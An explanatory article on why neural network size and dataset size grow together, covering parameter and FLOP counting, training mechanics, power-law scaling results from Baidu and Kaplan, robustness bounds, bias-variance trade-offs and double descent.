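# Why model size and dataset size grow together in deep learning, and what the growth costs

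## Model size, dataset size and how a network is trained

Deep learning is a way of programming a computer by example. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the network's outputs agree with a collection of examples. Networks and datasets have grown together for decades. The usual explanation is that a larger dataset needs a larger model, because a small one soon stops improving as examples are added, and that a larger model needs a larger dataset, because with too few examples it fits their quirks instead of the general pattern. Each increase in size requires more computation, memory and disk space.

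Both rules of thumb appear in the *Generalization* section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, and the history of image recognition fits them at least loosely. *CSC321 Lecture 12*, Grosse's slides for a University of Toronto course, compares two versions of LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, with AlexNet, the object recogniser that set off the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. The parameters in the table are the networks' adjustable numbers.

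| | LeNet (1989) | LeNet (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Parameters | 9,760 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Total operations | 11 billion | 412 billion | 200 quadrillion (estimate) |

Between 1989 and 2012, the number of training examples grew by a factor of about 165, while the number of parameters grew faster, by a factor of about 6,000. As a result, AlexNet had fifty parameters for every training image, while the earlier networks had about one. From here on, N stands for the number of parameters, D for the number of training examples and C for the computation that training takes.

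### Parameters, depth and operations

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes, uses a small network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output unit to reproduce the logical operation XOR. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged.

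A layer is a group of units that all take the same inputs. Here the two middle units form a hidden layer, and the output unit forms a layer by itself. A parameter is any weight or bias. The two hidden units and the output unit each have two weights and one bias, so the network has nine parameters. In general, a layer with m inputs and n units has m×n weights and n biases.

Depth is the number of layers with weights, so this network has depth two. The inputs do not count because they have no parameters. Width is the number of units in a layer, here two. In image networks, the units of a layer form a stack of grids called channels, and the width is the number of channels. Depth and width are hyperparameters, which are settings the designer chooses before training begins (Dive into Deep Learning, *Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons*).

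To process one input, each of the three units performs two multiplications and adds each product to a running total that starts from the bias. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-add, so the network needs six multiply-adds per input, not counting the small amount of work in the activation functions. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single multiplication or addition, so six multiply-adds are twelve FLOPs. Many computer vision papers, however, count a multiply-add as one FLOP, so a reader who compares their figures with those of other papers can be off by a factor of two.

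Small changes to the network affect these measures by different amounts. In the table below, each network's name lists the number of inputs, then the number of units in each layer.

| Network | Depth | Parameters | Multiply-adds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-1 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 2-4-1 (wider) | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| 2-2-2-1 (deeper) | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 2-2-1, reused at ten places along a longer input | 2 | 9 | 60 |

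The wider network has more parameters than the deeper one. The last row shows how reusing weights can increase the number of operations while N stays the same, and image networks rely on this kind of reuse. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole picture. In LeNet's first layer, by Grosse's count, 150 weights make 117,600 connections, since the layer applies each weight at 784 positions. A later layer in the same network is fully connected, meaning that every unit has its own weight for every input, so its 48,000 weights make 48,000 connections. The first layer therefore has 320 times fewer weights than the later one but does more than twice the arithmetic.

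Depth is an equally poor guide to N. Hanada also builds a network of depth three for 28-by-28-pixel images of digits, with four units in each hidden layer, 3,192 weights and 18 biases. Dive into Deep Learning's *Backpropagation* describes a network of depth two for images of the same size, with one hidden layer of 256 units. It has 203,530 parameters, over sixty times as many. So the number of layers, which rose from 8 to 152 among the winners of the ImageNet image-recognition contest, does not by itself determine a model's size.

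Capacity, the range of patterns a network can represent, tends to rise with N, but networks with the same N can differ in capacity. Without ReLU, each layer of the nine-parameter network only takes weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. As Hanada shows, the two layers are then equivalent to a single unit with two weights and one bias. The nine parameters give no more capacity than three, and the network cannot represent XOR, because no straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0. With ReLU, the same nine parameters can represent XOR.

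Training does not always find the right values. Starting from random values and training for 100,000 steps, Hanada got a good result only about once in three or four tries. Much larger networks face the same difficulty in principle. A theorem guarantees that a two-layer network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, but it does not specify how many units are enough or guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

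### How training works

Training repeats one four-part step many times. Dive into Deep Learning works through the first three parts on a 2-2-1 network with all biases at zero, using inputs 1 and 2 and a correct output of 0.

1. **Forward pass.** The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, so its total is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The second has weights 0 and 1, and its total is 2. The output unit has weights 2 and −1, and it produces 0·2 + 2·(−1) = −2.
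2. **Loss.** The loss is a single number for how wrong the output is. Here it is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, ½·(−2 − 0)² = 2.
3. **Backward pass.** This works out the gradient, which is, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The calculation starts at the output and moves towards the inputs, reusing each result on the way. The loss changes at a rate of −2 with the output. The weight from the second hidden unit multiplies a value of 2, so its gradient is −2 × 2 = −4. The rate for the second hidden unit itself is −2 × −1 = 2, which gives its two incoming weights gradients of 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4.
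4. **Update.** Every parameter moves a little against its gradient. The size of the move is the gradient times a small number called the learning rate.

With a learning rate of 0.1, updating the six weights and three biases moves the output from −2 to −0.28 and reduces the loss from 2 to about 0.04. Four of the nine parameters do not change. They belong to the first hidden unit or its connection to the output, and because ReLU has set that unit to zero, changing any of them slightly would not affect the output.

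This way of computing the gradient is usually called backpropagation, and it makes large values of N practical. The obvious alternative is to change one parameter at a time by a small amount and rerun the network to measure how the loss changes. For a network with a million parameters, that takes about a million forward passes, as Hanada points out, whereas backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

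A training step usually averages the gradient over a mini-batch, a small random group of examples, because going through the entire dataset for every update would be slow. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. For the 60,000 digit images in MNIST, which Hanada uses to train the small digit network, batches of 64 give 938 steps per epoch, the last with a half-full batch. A larger dataset means more steps per epoch, and a larger model means more arithmetic in each step, so their effects on the total computation multiply.

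Inference means using the trained network to produce answers. It runs only the forward pass, with the parameters fixed. On the 2-2-1 network, the forward pass takes six multiply-adds and the backward pass takes eight more: two for the output weights, two to carry the rate of change back to the hidden units and four for the hidden weights. In a deep network, almost every layer needs two multiply-adds in the backward pass for each one in the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same example. Training also has to keep every layer's output until the backward pass has used it, while inference can discard each layer's output once the next layer has been computed.

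What counts as one example depends on the data. In image recognition, an example is a picture with its label. Language models read text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and are usually trained to predict every token from the ones before it. Each token therefore counts as an example, so D for a language model is measured in tokens. D is the number of examples, not their size in bytes. ImageNet's contest set has 20 times as many pictures as MNIST, but by Grosse's figures it takes up over 800 times the space, 50 gigabytes against 60 megabytes.

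### Errors on new examples

Training aims for a low generalisation error, which is the average error on new examples from the same source as the training set. A falling training loss shows only that the network fits its training examples better. Measuring generalisation error exactly would take an endless supply of new examples, so practitioners estimate it on a test set kept out of training. They usually hold back a validation set as well and use it to choose between designs. If they used the test set to choose, they would favour designs that happen to do well on it, and its error would no longer be a fair estimate.

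Hanada illustrates overfitting with six points scattered around the curve y = x². A polynomial of degree five has six adjustable coefficients, enough to pass exactly through all six points. Its training error is zero, but outside the range of the data it moves far from the true curve. The model has fitted the random variation in its examples, and its error on new ones rises. A straight line underfits, because it cannot bend and so misses the pattern even in the points it has. According to Dive into Deep Learning, an underfitting model has a high error on both the training and the validation data, with little difference between the two, whereas an overfitting model has a training error far below its validation error.

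A learning curve plots generalisation error against D for a fixed model. Gardos (2026), in *Generalization recap*, slides for a data science course at Boston University, contrasts two examples. When a straight line is fitted to data from a cubic curve, training and validation error quickly converge on a level well above the noise in the data, and more data doesn't lower them. When a polynomial of degree twelve is fitted to ten points, training error is near zero and validation error is large, and the gap narrows only as points are added. More data helps in the second case, but so would a simpler model.

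N and D alone are not enough to predict which of these curves a deep network will follow. Deep networks for classification can typically fit every training example perfectly, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*. Judging by the polynomial, they should overfit badly, but they often generalise well. The claim that larger models need more data therefore has to rest on experiments rather than on a simple comparison of parameter and example counts.

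### Power laws

For large networks, the learning curve often follows a power law over a wide range. A power law has the form y = a·x^b, so multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. Hanada gives an example from 2020 experiments on language models, in which the loss was proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the dataset size. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word, averaged over the text.

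Ten times the data multiplies this loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80, a cut of 20 per cent. The cut is the same whether the dataset grows from one million tokens to ten million or from one billion to ten billion, but the first step takes 9 million new tokens and the second takes 9 billion. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 per cent. To halve the loss, D must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.095), roughly 1,500. This factor is so large because the small exponent is in the denominator of the power. With an exponent of −0.5, four times the data would be enough.

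Loss depends on model size in a similar way. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) describes the test loss of well-trained networks as a power law in the number of parameters, N, when data is plentiful, and the pattern holds for many kinds of data. In Hanada's example the exponent for N is −0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5 per cent.

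These returns are small but worth having for two reasons. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so researchers can measure small, cheap models and forecast how a large one will perform before paying to train it. Small gains per word also compound over a text. If the loss per word falls by 0.1, the probability that the model assigns to a 100-word passage rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

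## Why more data calls for a larger model

A network of fixed size improves as its training set grows, until it has used up its capacity and its error levels off. A larger network's error levels off after more examples and at a lower value. If this holds in general, the best size for a network rises with the number of examples, D.

A simple formula describes the learning curve of a fixed-size network:

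error = a·D^b + c

The exponent b is negative, so the term a·D^b shrinks as data accumulates. The constant c is the error that remains when the network has no capacity left. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues fitted this formula to two German-to-English translation networks, with 17 million and 48 million parameters. The formula matched the measured errors to within 0.6 per cent on average.

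For the smaller network b was −0.36, so ten times the data cuts a·D^b by 56 per cent and leaves c unchanged. If the two terms are equal at some dataset size, the next tenfold increase in data lowers the total error by 28 per cent, the second by 17 per cent, and the third by 9 per cent.

Hestness and colleagues also picked the best network size for each amount of data. The resulting error curve was a power law with an exponent of −0.128 and needed no floor. The error falls more slowly at first, but every tenfold increase in data cuts it by about 26 per cent for as long as the power law lasts.

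### The Baidu experiments

The translation networks were part of a larger project at Baidu, a Chinese internet company. The researchers used about 50 years of processor time on four tasks: translating, predicting text, classifying images and transcribing speech. For each task they shuffled a large dataset and drew subsets from it, each about twice the size of the one before, until the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. They tested every network on one validation set that shared no examples with the subsets.

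They also removed most regularisation, techniques that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Weight decay, for example, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Without regularisation, a network's size has a clearer effect on how well it fits. The main translation runs kept dropout, which switches off random units during training, but runs without dropout gave similar learning-curve exponents.

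To find the best model size, the researchers started with the smallest subset. They trained many networks with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. For the next subset, they scaled up the best size, trained new networks around that size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the batch size and learning rate.

For images and text, the best number of parameters followed a power law in D. The image networks were ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The text networks were recurrent networks, which read one word or character at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier ones. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured exponents.

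| Task and network | Exponent of best size | Parameters for 10 times the data | Parameters for 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images, ResNets | 0.573 | ×3.7 | ×14 |
| Words, two-layer recurrent network | 0.69 | ×4.9 | ×24 |
| Words, four-layer recurrent network | 0.78 | ×6.0 | ×36 |
| Characters, plain gradient steps | 0.78 | ×6.0 | ×36 |
| Characters, Adam | 0.92 | ×8.3 | ×69 |

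With ten times as many images, a network needs 10^0.573, or about 3.7, times as many parameters. If a network of 10 million parameters suits 100,000 images, one of 37 million suits a million images. The larger network has 37 parameters per image, compared with 100 for the smaller one. With a hundred times as many words, a network needs 100^0.69, or about 24, times as many parameters. The researchers gave that exponent a margin of 5 per cent, so the multiplier could be from 20 to 28.

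All the exponents are below one, so N grows more slowly than D. The exponents describe only growth, and the starting size can be large. The best ResNets had at least 3.4 million parameters even on the smallest subsets, which had as few as one picture for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the networks did little better than guessing.

The speech experiments showed saturation most directly. The researchers trained Deep Speech 2, a mostly recurrent network, in several sizes on up to 11,940 hours of recordings. The version with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of training data, and the version with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. A version with 87 million parameters stayed close to the power law with much more data.

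Between the two smaller networks, 3.5 times the parameters delayed the plateau until there was 5 times the data. This gives an exponent of about 0.78, in line with the text networks, but it rests on two points. Hestness and colleagues did not fit an exponent for speech because they had tried too few sizes.

### Why the exponent should lie between one half and one

Hestness and colleagues expected exponents between 0.5 and 1 because of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of capacity from learning theory. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a network can label in every possible way using two labels, which is roughly the number of arbitrary examples it can memorise.

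For networks of ReLU units, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters, N, times the depth. If the depth stays fixed and the width grows, the VC dimension grows in proportion to N, so memorising D examples takes a number of parameters proportional to D, an exponent of 1. If the width stays fixed and the depth grows, the depth is also proportional to N, so the VC dimension grows as N² and N has to grow only as the square root of D, an exponent of 0.5.

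Both figures assume labels with no pattern. Real data has regularities, and one parameter can serve many examples that share a regularity, so real networks should need fewer parameters. The word networks fit this reasoning, because they grew in width at a fixed depth, which would give an exponent of 1 for arbitrary labels, but the measured exponents were 0.69 and 0.78. Strong regularities could also push the exponent below 0.5, so the lower end of the range is only a rough guide.

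The exponent from an older experiment also falls within the range. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, traces such studies back to Banko and Brill, who in 2001 trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Hestness and colleagues estimated from the published results that the best model size grew as the dataset size raised to a power of about 0.72. Those programs were not deep networks, so the pattern may come partly from language itself.

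### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Memorising D labels takes about D parameters, much as solving D equations takes D unknowns. Image networks often have far more than that, and AlexNet had fifty parameters for every training picture. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proposed that the extra parameters are needed to fit the examples smoothly, which takes about D·k parameters if each example consists of k numbers, such as the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

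A smooth network is one whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little. The Lipschitz constant L measures this: it is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Bubeck and Sellke proved that any network that fits noisy training data more closely than the noise level must satisfy, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(D·k/N)

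With one parameter per example, L must be at least about √k, which is 28 for MNIST, so a slight change to a picture could greatly affect the answer. With D·k parameters, the lower limit falls to about 1, which makes a smooth fit possible.

The proof has three steps:

1. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A function fixed before the data arrives therefore has a chance of at most about e^(−D·k/L²) of matching D noisy labels.
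2. A network with N parameters can represent roughly e^N functions that differ noticeably from one another.
3. The chance that at least one of these functions fits is at most e^(N − D·k/L²). This is negligible unless N is at least about D·k/L², which rearranges to the inequality above.

The limit is close to the best possible, because a function that stores every example and its label, and places a smooth bump on each example, needs only D·(k+1) numbers.

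The theorem requires noisy labels, parameters of limited size and suitably spread-out inputs. Applying it to real pictures also means guessing k, the effective number of dimensions, which is much smaller than the number of pixels because neighbouring pixels are related. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke took k to be between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks that resisted small, deliberate changes to the digits had between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The ranges overlap, but Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative.

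For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, and they suggested that robust ImageNet networks might not exist yet because nobody had built one large enough. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) disagreed in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. They dropped the assumption about how the inputs are spread and proved a weaker limit, L ≥ √(D/N), under which about D parameters may be enough. They also pointed to ImageNet networks with 10 to 100 million parameters that, in their view, already fit the data robustly. Both theorems prove only that smaller networks can't fit the data smoothly, so neither guarantees a smooth fit at a given size.

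Both theorems require N to grow in proportion to D, which is faster than the growth that Hestness and colleagues measured. The results are compatible because Hestness's team looked for the lowest validation loss, whereas the theorems cover networks that fit their training data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that their conclusion does not apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise.

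### A tiny network that kept improving

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study in high-energy physics (HEP), provides a hard case for the premise. The physicists trained networks on about 11 billion simulated jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The networks learned to identify the kind of particle that started each jet.

Their networks were transformers, which process all parts of an input together and let each part draw directly on the others. The smallest had about 10,000 parameters, nearly the same number as LeNet in 1989. LeNet trained on 7,291 digits, while the small transformer kept improving steeply until it had trained on a few hundred million jets, after which its size began to limit it.

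That is tens of thousands of examples for every parameter. The network did eventually reach its limit, and larger ones reached lower losses, so the premise still holds. But the number of examples per parameter is a poor guide to where the limit lies. In another experiment, the same physicists compressed each jet into 128 numbers and trained networks with one hidden layer on those numbers. Size began to matter at about 100,000 jets, or only about 90 examples per parameter for the smallest network, which had eight hidden units and about 1,100 parameters and lost its advantage at that point.

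The main experiment may also exaggerate how long the small network kept learning from new data, because each network saw each jet only once. More jets therefore meant more training steps, and some of the improvement may have come from the longer training. When the physicists repeated data, networks that were small for their dataset benefited from many passes over the same jets, while large ones began to overfit after about four.

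The physicists also compared network sizes at equal computation. A small network can process more jets than a large one with the same amount of arithmetic, so it can outperform the large one even if it would do worse on the same jets.

### What decides where the ceiling lies

A learning curve can flatten even when the network has more capacity than it needs, because some errors come from the data. No network can remove the errors caused by wrong labels or by jets whose recorded particles do not reveal their origin. The floor c in the formula includes these errors as well as those due to limited size. The only way to tell how much of c was due to size is to train a larger network and measure how far the floor drops.

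The physicists varied the amount of information in the inputs by compressing jets into between 8 and 128 numbers, then trained networks of many sizes on each version. With more numbers, the networks could reach a lower loss but needed more computation to do so. In the main experiment, transformers that received only the energy and momentum of each particle came close to the lowest loss they could reach, while those with fuller descriptions were still improving. Better measurements would have helped the transformers with sparse inputs more than extra parameters.

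The practical way to find out why a network has stopped improving is to train a larger one on the same data. In the speech experiments, the network with 87 million parameters kept improving where the small ones had stopped, so the small ones had run out of capacity. If the larger network stops at the same error, the cause is probably the data or the training procedure.

A network can seem to reach its limit because of how it was trained. On the largest subsets, Baidu's text networks had higher errors than the power law predicted, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. The best model size depends on the training method as well as the data. Character networks trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, reached errors about 5 per cent lower than those trained with plain gradient steps, but their best sizes were 8 to 11 times as large.

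It is also hard to predict from the earlier part of a loss curve where the loss will stop falling. The physicists built an artificial task with a known minimum loss of 0.01 and found that the loss followed a straight power law until it was very close to that minimum.

### Do the 2017 results hold for transformers?

Hestness and colleagues tested recurrent and convolutional networks, whereas today's language models are mostly transformers. Transformers also level off at a fixed size, but their best size does not grow at the rates measured in 2017. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and fitted one formula to the loss:

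loss = [(N₀/N)^0.74 + D₀/D]^0.103

N₀ and D₀ are constants, about 6.4 × 10^13 parameters and 1.8 × 10^13 tokens. As D grows, the second term approaches zero and the loss approaches a floor that depends only on N. For a network with a billion parameters, the two terms are equal at about 5 billion tokens, where the loss is 7 per cent above the floor. At 50 billion tokens, the loss is 1 per cent above it.

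A model of a given size probably keeps improving with more data for longer than the formula predicts. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers now train some small models on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. That is forty times the amount at which the formula leaves just 1 per cent to gain. Developers would have little reason to train so far past that point if the gains had really levelled off there.

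The growth rate differs more sharply. In the 2020 formula, the two terms are equal when D is proportional to N^0.74, so N grows as D^1.35, faster than the data. The Baidu exponents were all below one. Kaplan and colleagues noted this disagreement, which comes partly from the question each group asked. Hestness and colleagues looked for the model size with the lowest validation loss and used little regularisation. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much data a network needs to avoid noticeable overfitting, using dropout and stopping training when the test loss stopped falling.

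A model's architecture also affects its performance and its best size. Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on the same text as transformers matched them on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the best size for a given computing budget is larger for xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, than for a transformer.

Transformers do show a best size under ordinary training, though the most serious doubt is whether one exists at all. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) reports training six sizes of transformer on gene activity from 200,000 cells, and the largest did slightly worse than the next one down. Kim and colleagues found the same with 200 million tokens of web text, where a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million.

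They then tuned the weight decay for each size, raising it to more than 30 times the usual value for the largest networks. The loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, following the formula 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. The formula gives about 3.51 at 600 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and it approaches 3.43 as N grows. Other training methods reached a lower loss on the same tokens. For example, a network of only 300 million parameters reached 3.36 when it also trained on text generated by a group of eight networks that had learned from those 200 million tokens. Hestness and colleagues had removed weight decay, so their best sizes partly reflect the point at which an unregularised network starts to overfit. With tuned regularisation, extra parameters kept helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

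## Why a larger model calls for more data, and when it does not

Classical statistics favors small models when data is scarce. For a fixed number of examples, D, adding parameters reduces the error from the model being too simple but increases the error from fitting noise. Total error is lowest at some intermediate size, which grows with D. Deep networks only sometimes behave this way. Some do worse once they are too large for their data, but many just stop improving, and under certain conditions the error rises and then falls again as the network grows.

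### Bias and variance

Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of D examples, and compares the models' predictions for one new input. The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. For squared error, the average over all the models is

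error = bias² + variance + noise

The last term is the random part of the answers, which no model can predict. If there is no noise, the correct answer is 10, and two models predict 7 and 11, their average is 9, so bias² is 1. Each prediction lies 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5, the sum of bias² and variance.

An underfitting model misses the pattern in the same way whichever sample it is trained on, so it has high bias. Overfitting leads to high variance, because the model's fit depends on the noise in its training sample.

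The simplest case is a weighted sum of N fixed functions, such as the powers of x in a polynomial, with weights that minimise the squared error. When N is far below D, the model's variance is about N/D times the noise. The bias depends on the task. The table assumes that bias² is 1/N and the noise is 1, and its totals exclude the noise.

| Parameters | Bias² | Variance, 400 examples | Total, 400 examples | Variance, 1,600 examples | Total, 1,600 examples |
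|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 | 0.003 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | **0.100** | 0.013 | 0.063 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.025 | **0.050** |
| 80 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.050 | 0.063 |

Quadrupling the data doubles the best model size. With more data, a poor choice of size also raises the error less. A model with 80 parameters has about twice the lowest possible error with 400 examples, but only 25 per cent more than the lowest with 1,600. If bias² falls as 1/N^a, the best size grows as D^(1/(1+a)), which is always slower than D. Baidu's researchers also measured exponents below one.

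### A network with 1,202 layers

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested a very large network on a small dataset, CIFAR-10. It has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. They trained ResNets of several depths, keeping the width the same.

| Layers | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
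| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which had an average error of 6.61 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.16. The 1,202-layer network's error was about eight standard deviations above that average, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The larger network trained successfully. Its training error was below 0.1 per cent, similar to that of the 110-layer network, whereas very deep networks without shortcuts do badly even on their training images. He and colleagues attributed its worse test error to overfitting and suggested that 19.4 million parameters might be more than such a small dataset needs.

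They used weight decay and randomly shifted and flipped the pictures, but they did not use dropout, and they thought stronger regularisation might improve the results. The experiment therefore shows that this network was too large for this dataset under this training method. It changed only the depth, so a wider network with the same number of parameters might have behaved differently.

### Error that falls, rises and falls again

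Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that error often rises as a model becomes too large, then falls again once the model grows past the interpolation threshold, the size at which it first fits all its training examples exactly. They called this pattern double descent. The bias and variance argument predicts instead that error keeps rising.

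In their clearest experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 MNIST images. They kept the first layer's random starting weights and trained only the second layer, so finding the best weights meant solving linear equations. As the number of trained weights per output grew, the test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 weights, one for each image, where the network was useless as a classifier. With more weights, the error dropped again, to below its lowest value before the peak.

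Ordinary two-layer networks showed a similar curve when trained on 4,000 images of digits. Each image requires ten outputs, one per category, so an exact fit takes about 40,000 parameters. Test error peaked near that number, which corresponds to a network of only about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed double descent.

The peak comes from variance. The N/D rule in the polynomial example holds only for small N. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and training picks the exact fit with the smallest weights whenever several exist, noise in the labels adds this much error:

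- N/(D − N − 1) times the noise when N is below D − 1
- D/(N − D − 1) times the noise when N is above D + 1

| Parameters, with 100 examples | Error added by noise of size 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives the reason. At the threshold, a model has just enough freedom to fit the sample, so small changes in the noise change the whole fit. Far past the threshold, many exact fits exist, and training can select a smooth one. Error still decomposes into bias and variance, but variance does not always grow with N.

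### When more data hurts

The same formula implies that more data can increase the error due to noise when the model's size is fixed. With 100 parameters, going from 50 examples to 90 raises this error from about 1 to 10, and it takes 200 examples to bring it back to 1. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect, in which extra examples push a model towards its threshold.

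Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for double descent in deep networks. They replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches a training error close to zero. Longer training raises this number, and randomly shifting and flipping the training images lowers it. They proposed that increasing the effective complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above D, but may raise test error when it is close to D.

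They tested this in three ways:

- **Size.** They trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, for 4,000 epochs each. On CIFAR-100 the test error peaked at the threshold. On CIFAR-10 it only levelled off there, but a peak appeared when they gave some of the pictures wrong labels.
- **Training time.** With wrong labels in the data, a large network's test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every example, and then fell again.
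- **Data.** More examples lowered the error curve but also moved its peak towards larger networks. For convolutional networks of intermediate size on CIFAR-10, the two effects cancelled, and four times the data brought no improvement. For some transformers that translated German into English, 18,000 training sentences gave a worse result than 4,000.

The 1,202-layer network seems to conflict with their proposal. It and the 110-layer network both fitted their training pictures almost perfectly, but the larger network did worse on new ones. The experiments differed in more than size, though. Nakkiran and colleagues widened their networks instead of deepening them and trained for thousands of epochs, while He and colleagues trained for about 160.

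Most of the peaks also disappear if training stops when the error on held-out examples is lowest, because the network then never fits its training set exactly and so never reaches the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100. They never saw more data hurt performance when training stopped at the best point.

### Why training can favour simple solutions

A model with more parameters than training examples can fit its data in infinitely many ways, most of which would predict new examples badly. The fit it learns depends on the training method.

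Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit the example. Gradient descent that starts from zero changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so the second weight stays twice as large as the first, and training ends at (1, 2). Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares, which is 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0) and 10 for (3, 1). Gradient descent from zero also reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights in any other linear model trained with squared error.

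Small weights tend to mean a smooth function. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with a sum of 40 random ReLU units and then with 4,000. After adjusting for the number of units, the larger model's weights were less than a quarter as large as the smaller model's, and its curve was visibly smoother. With more parameters, the model could fit the points exactly in more ways, including smoother ones.

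Polynomials show the same pattern. Hanada's degree-five polynomial through six points is at the threshold, where generalization is worst. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) describes a degree-1,000 polynomial, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain how this can happen with polynomials written in a suitable form. If the high-degree terms are small, using them takes large coefficients, so gradient descent fits as much as it can with the low-degree terms and uses the high-degree terms only for the remaining noise. In their experiments, a model with fewer parameters than examples needed a carefully chosen degree. Once the parameters outnumbered the examples, any sufficiently large degree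 worked well.

The evidence is weaker for deep networks. Lavie and colleagues describe deep networks' preference for simple solutions as a hypothesis, and they distinguish overfitting that is harmless, overfitting that does moderate damage, and overfitting that ruins the predictions everywhere. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous results on double descent for linear regression and related models, but no complete theory for deep networks.

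*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that double descent also occurs in linear models and that physicists had described it about three decades earlier. Past the threshold, larger models reach a similar training loss with solutions that compress better, and compressibility is another measure of simplicity. If a trained network compresses to b bits without losing accuracy on its training data, the gap between its training and test error is at most about √(b/D), apart from logarithmic factors. A network with a very large N can therefore have the same guarantee as a much smaller one.

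### Does double descent matter in practice?

Ordinary training practice is one of two things that keep most large networks away from the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that early stopping and similar methods remove the peak, which may be why it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and image transformers.

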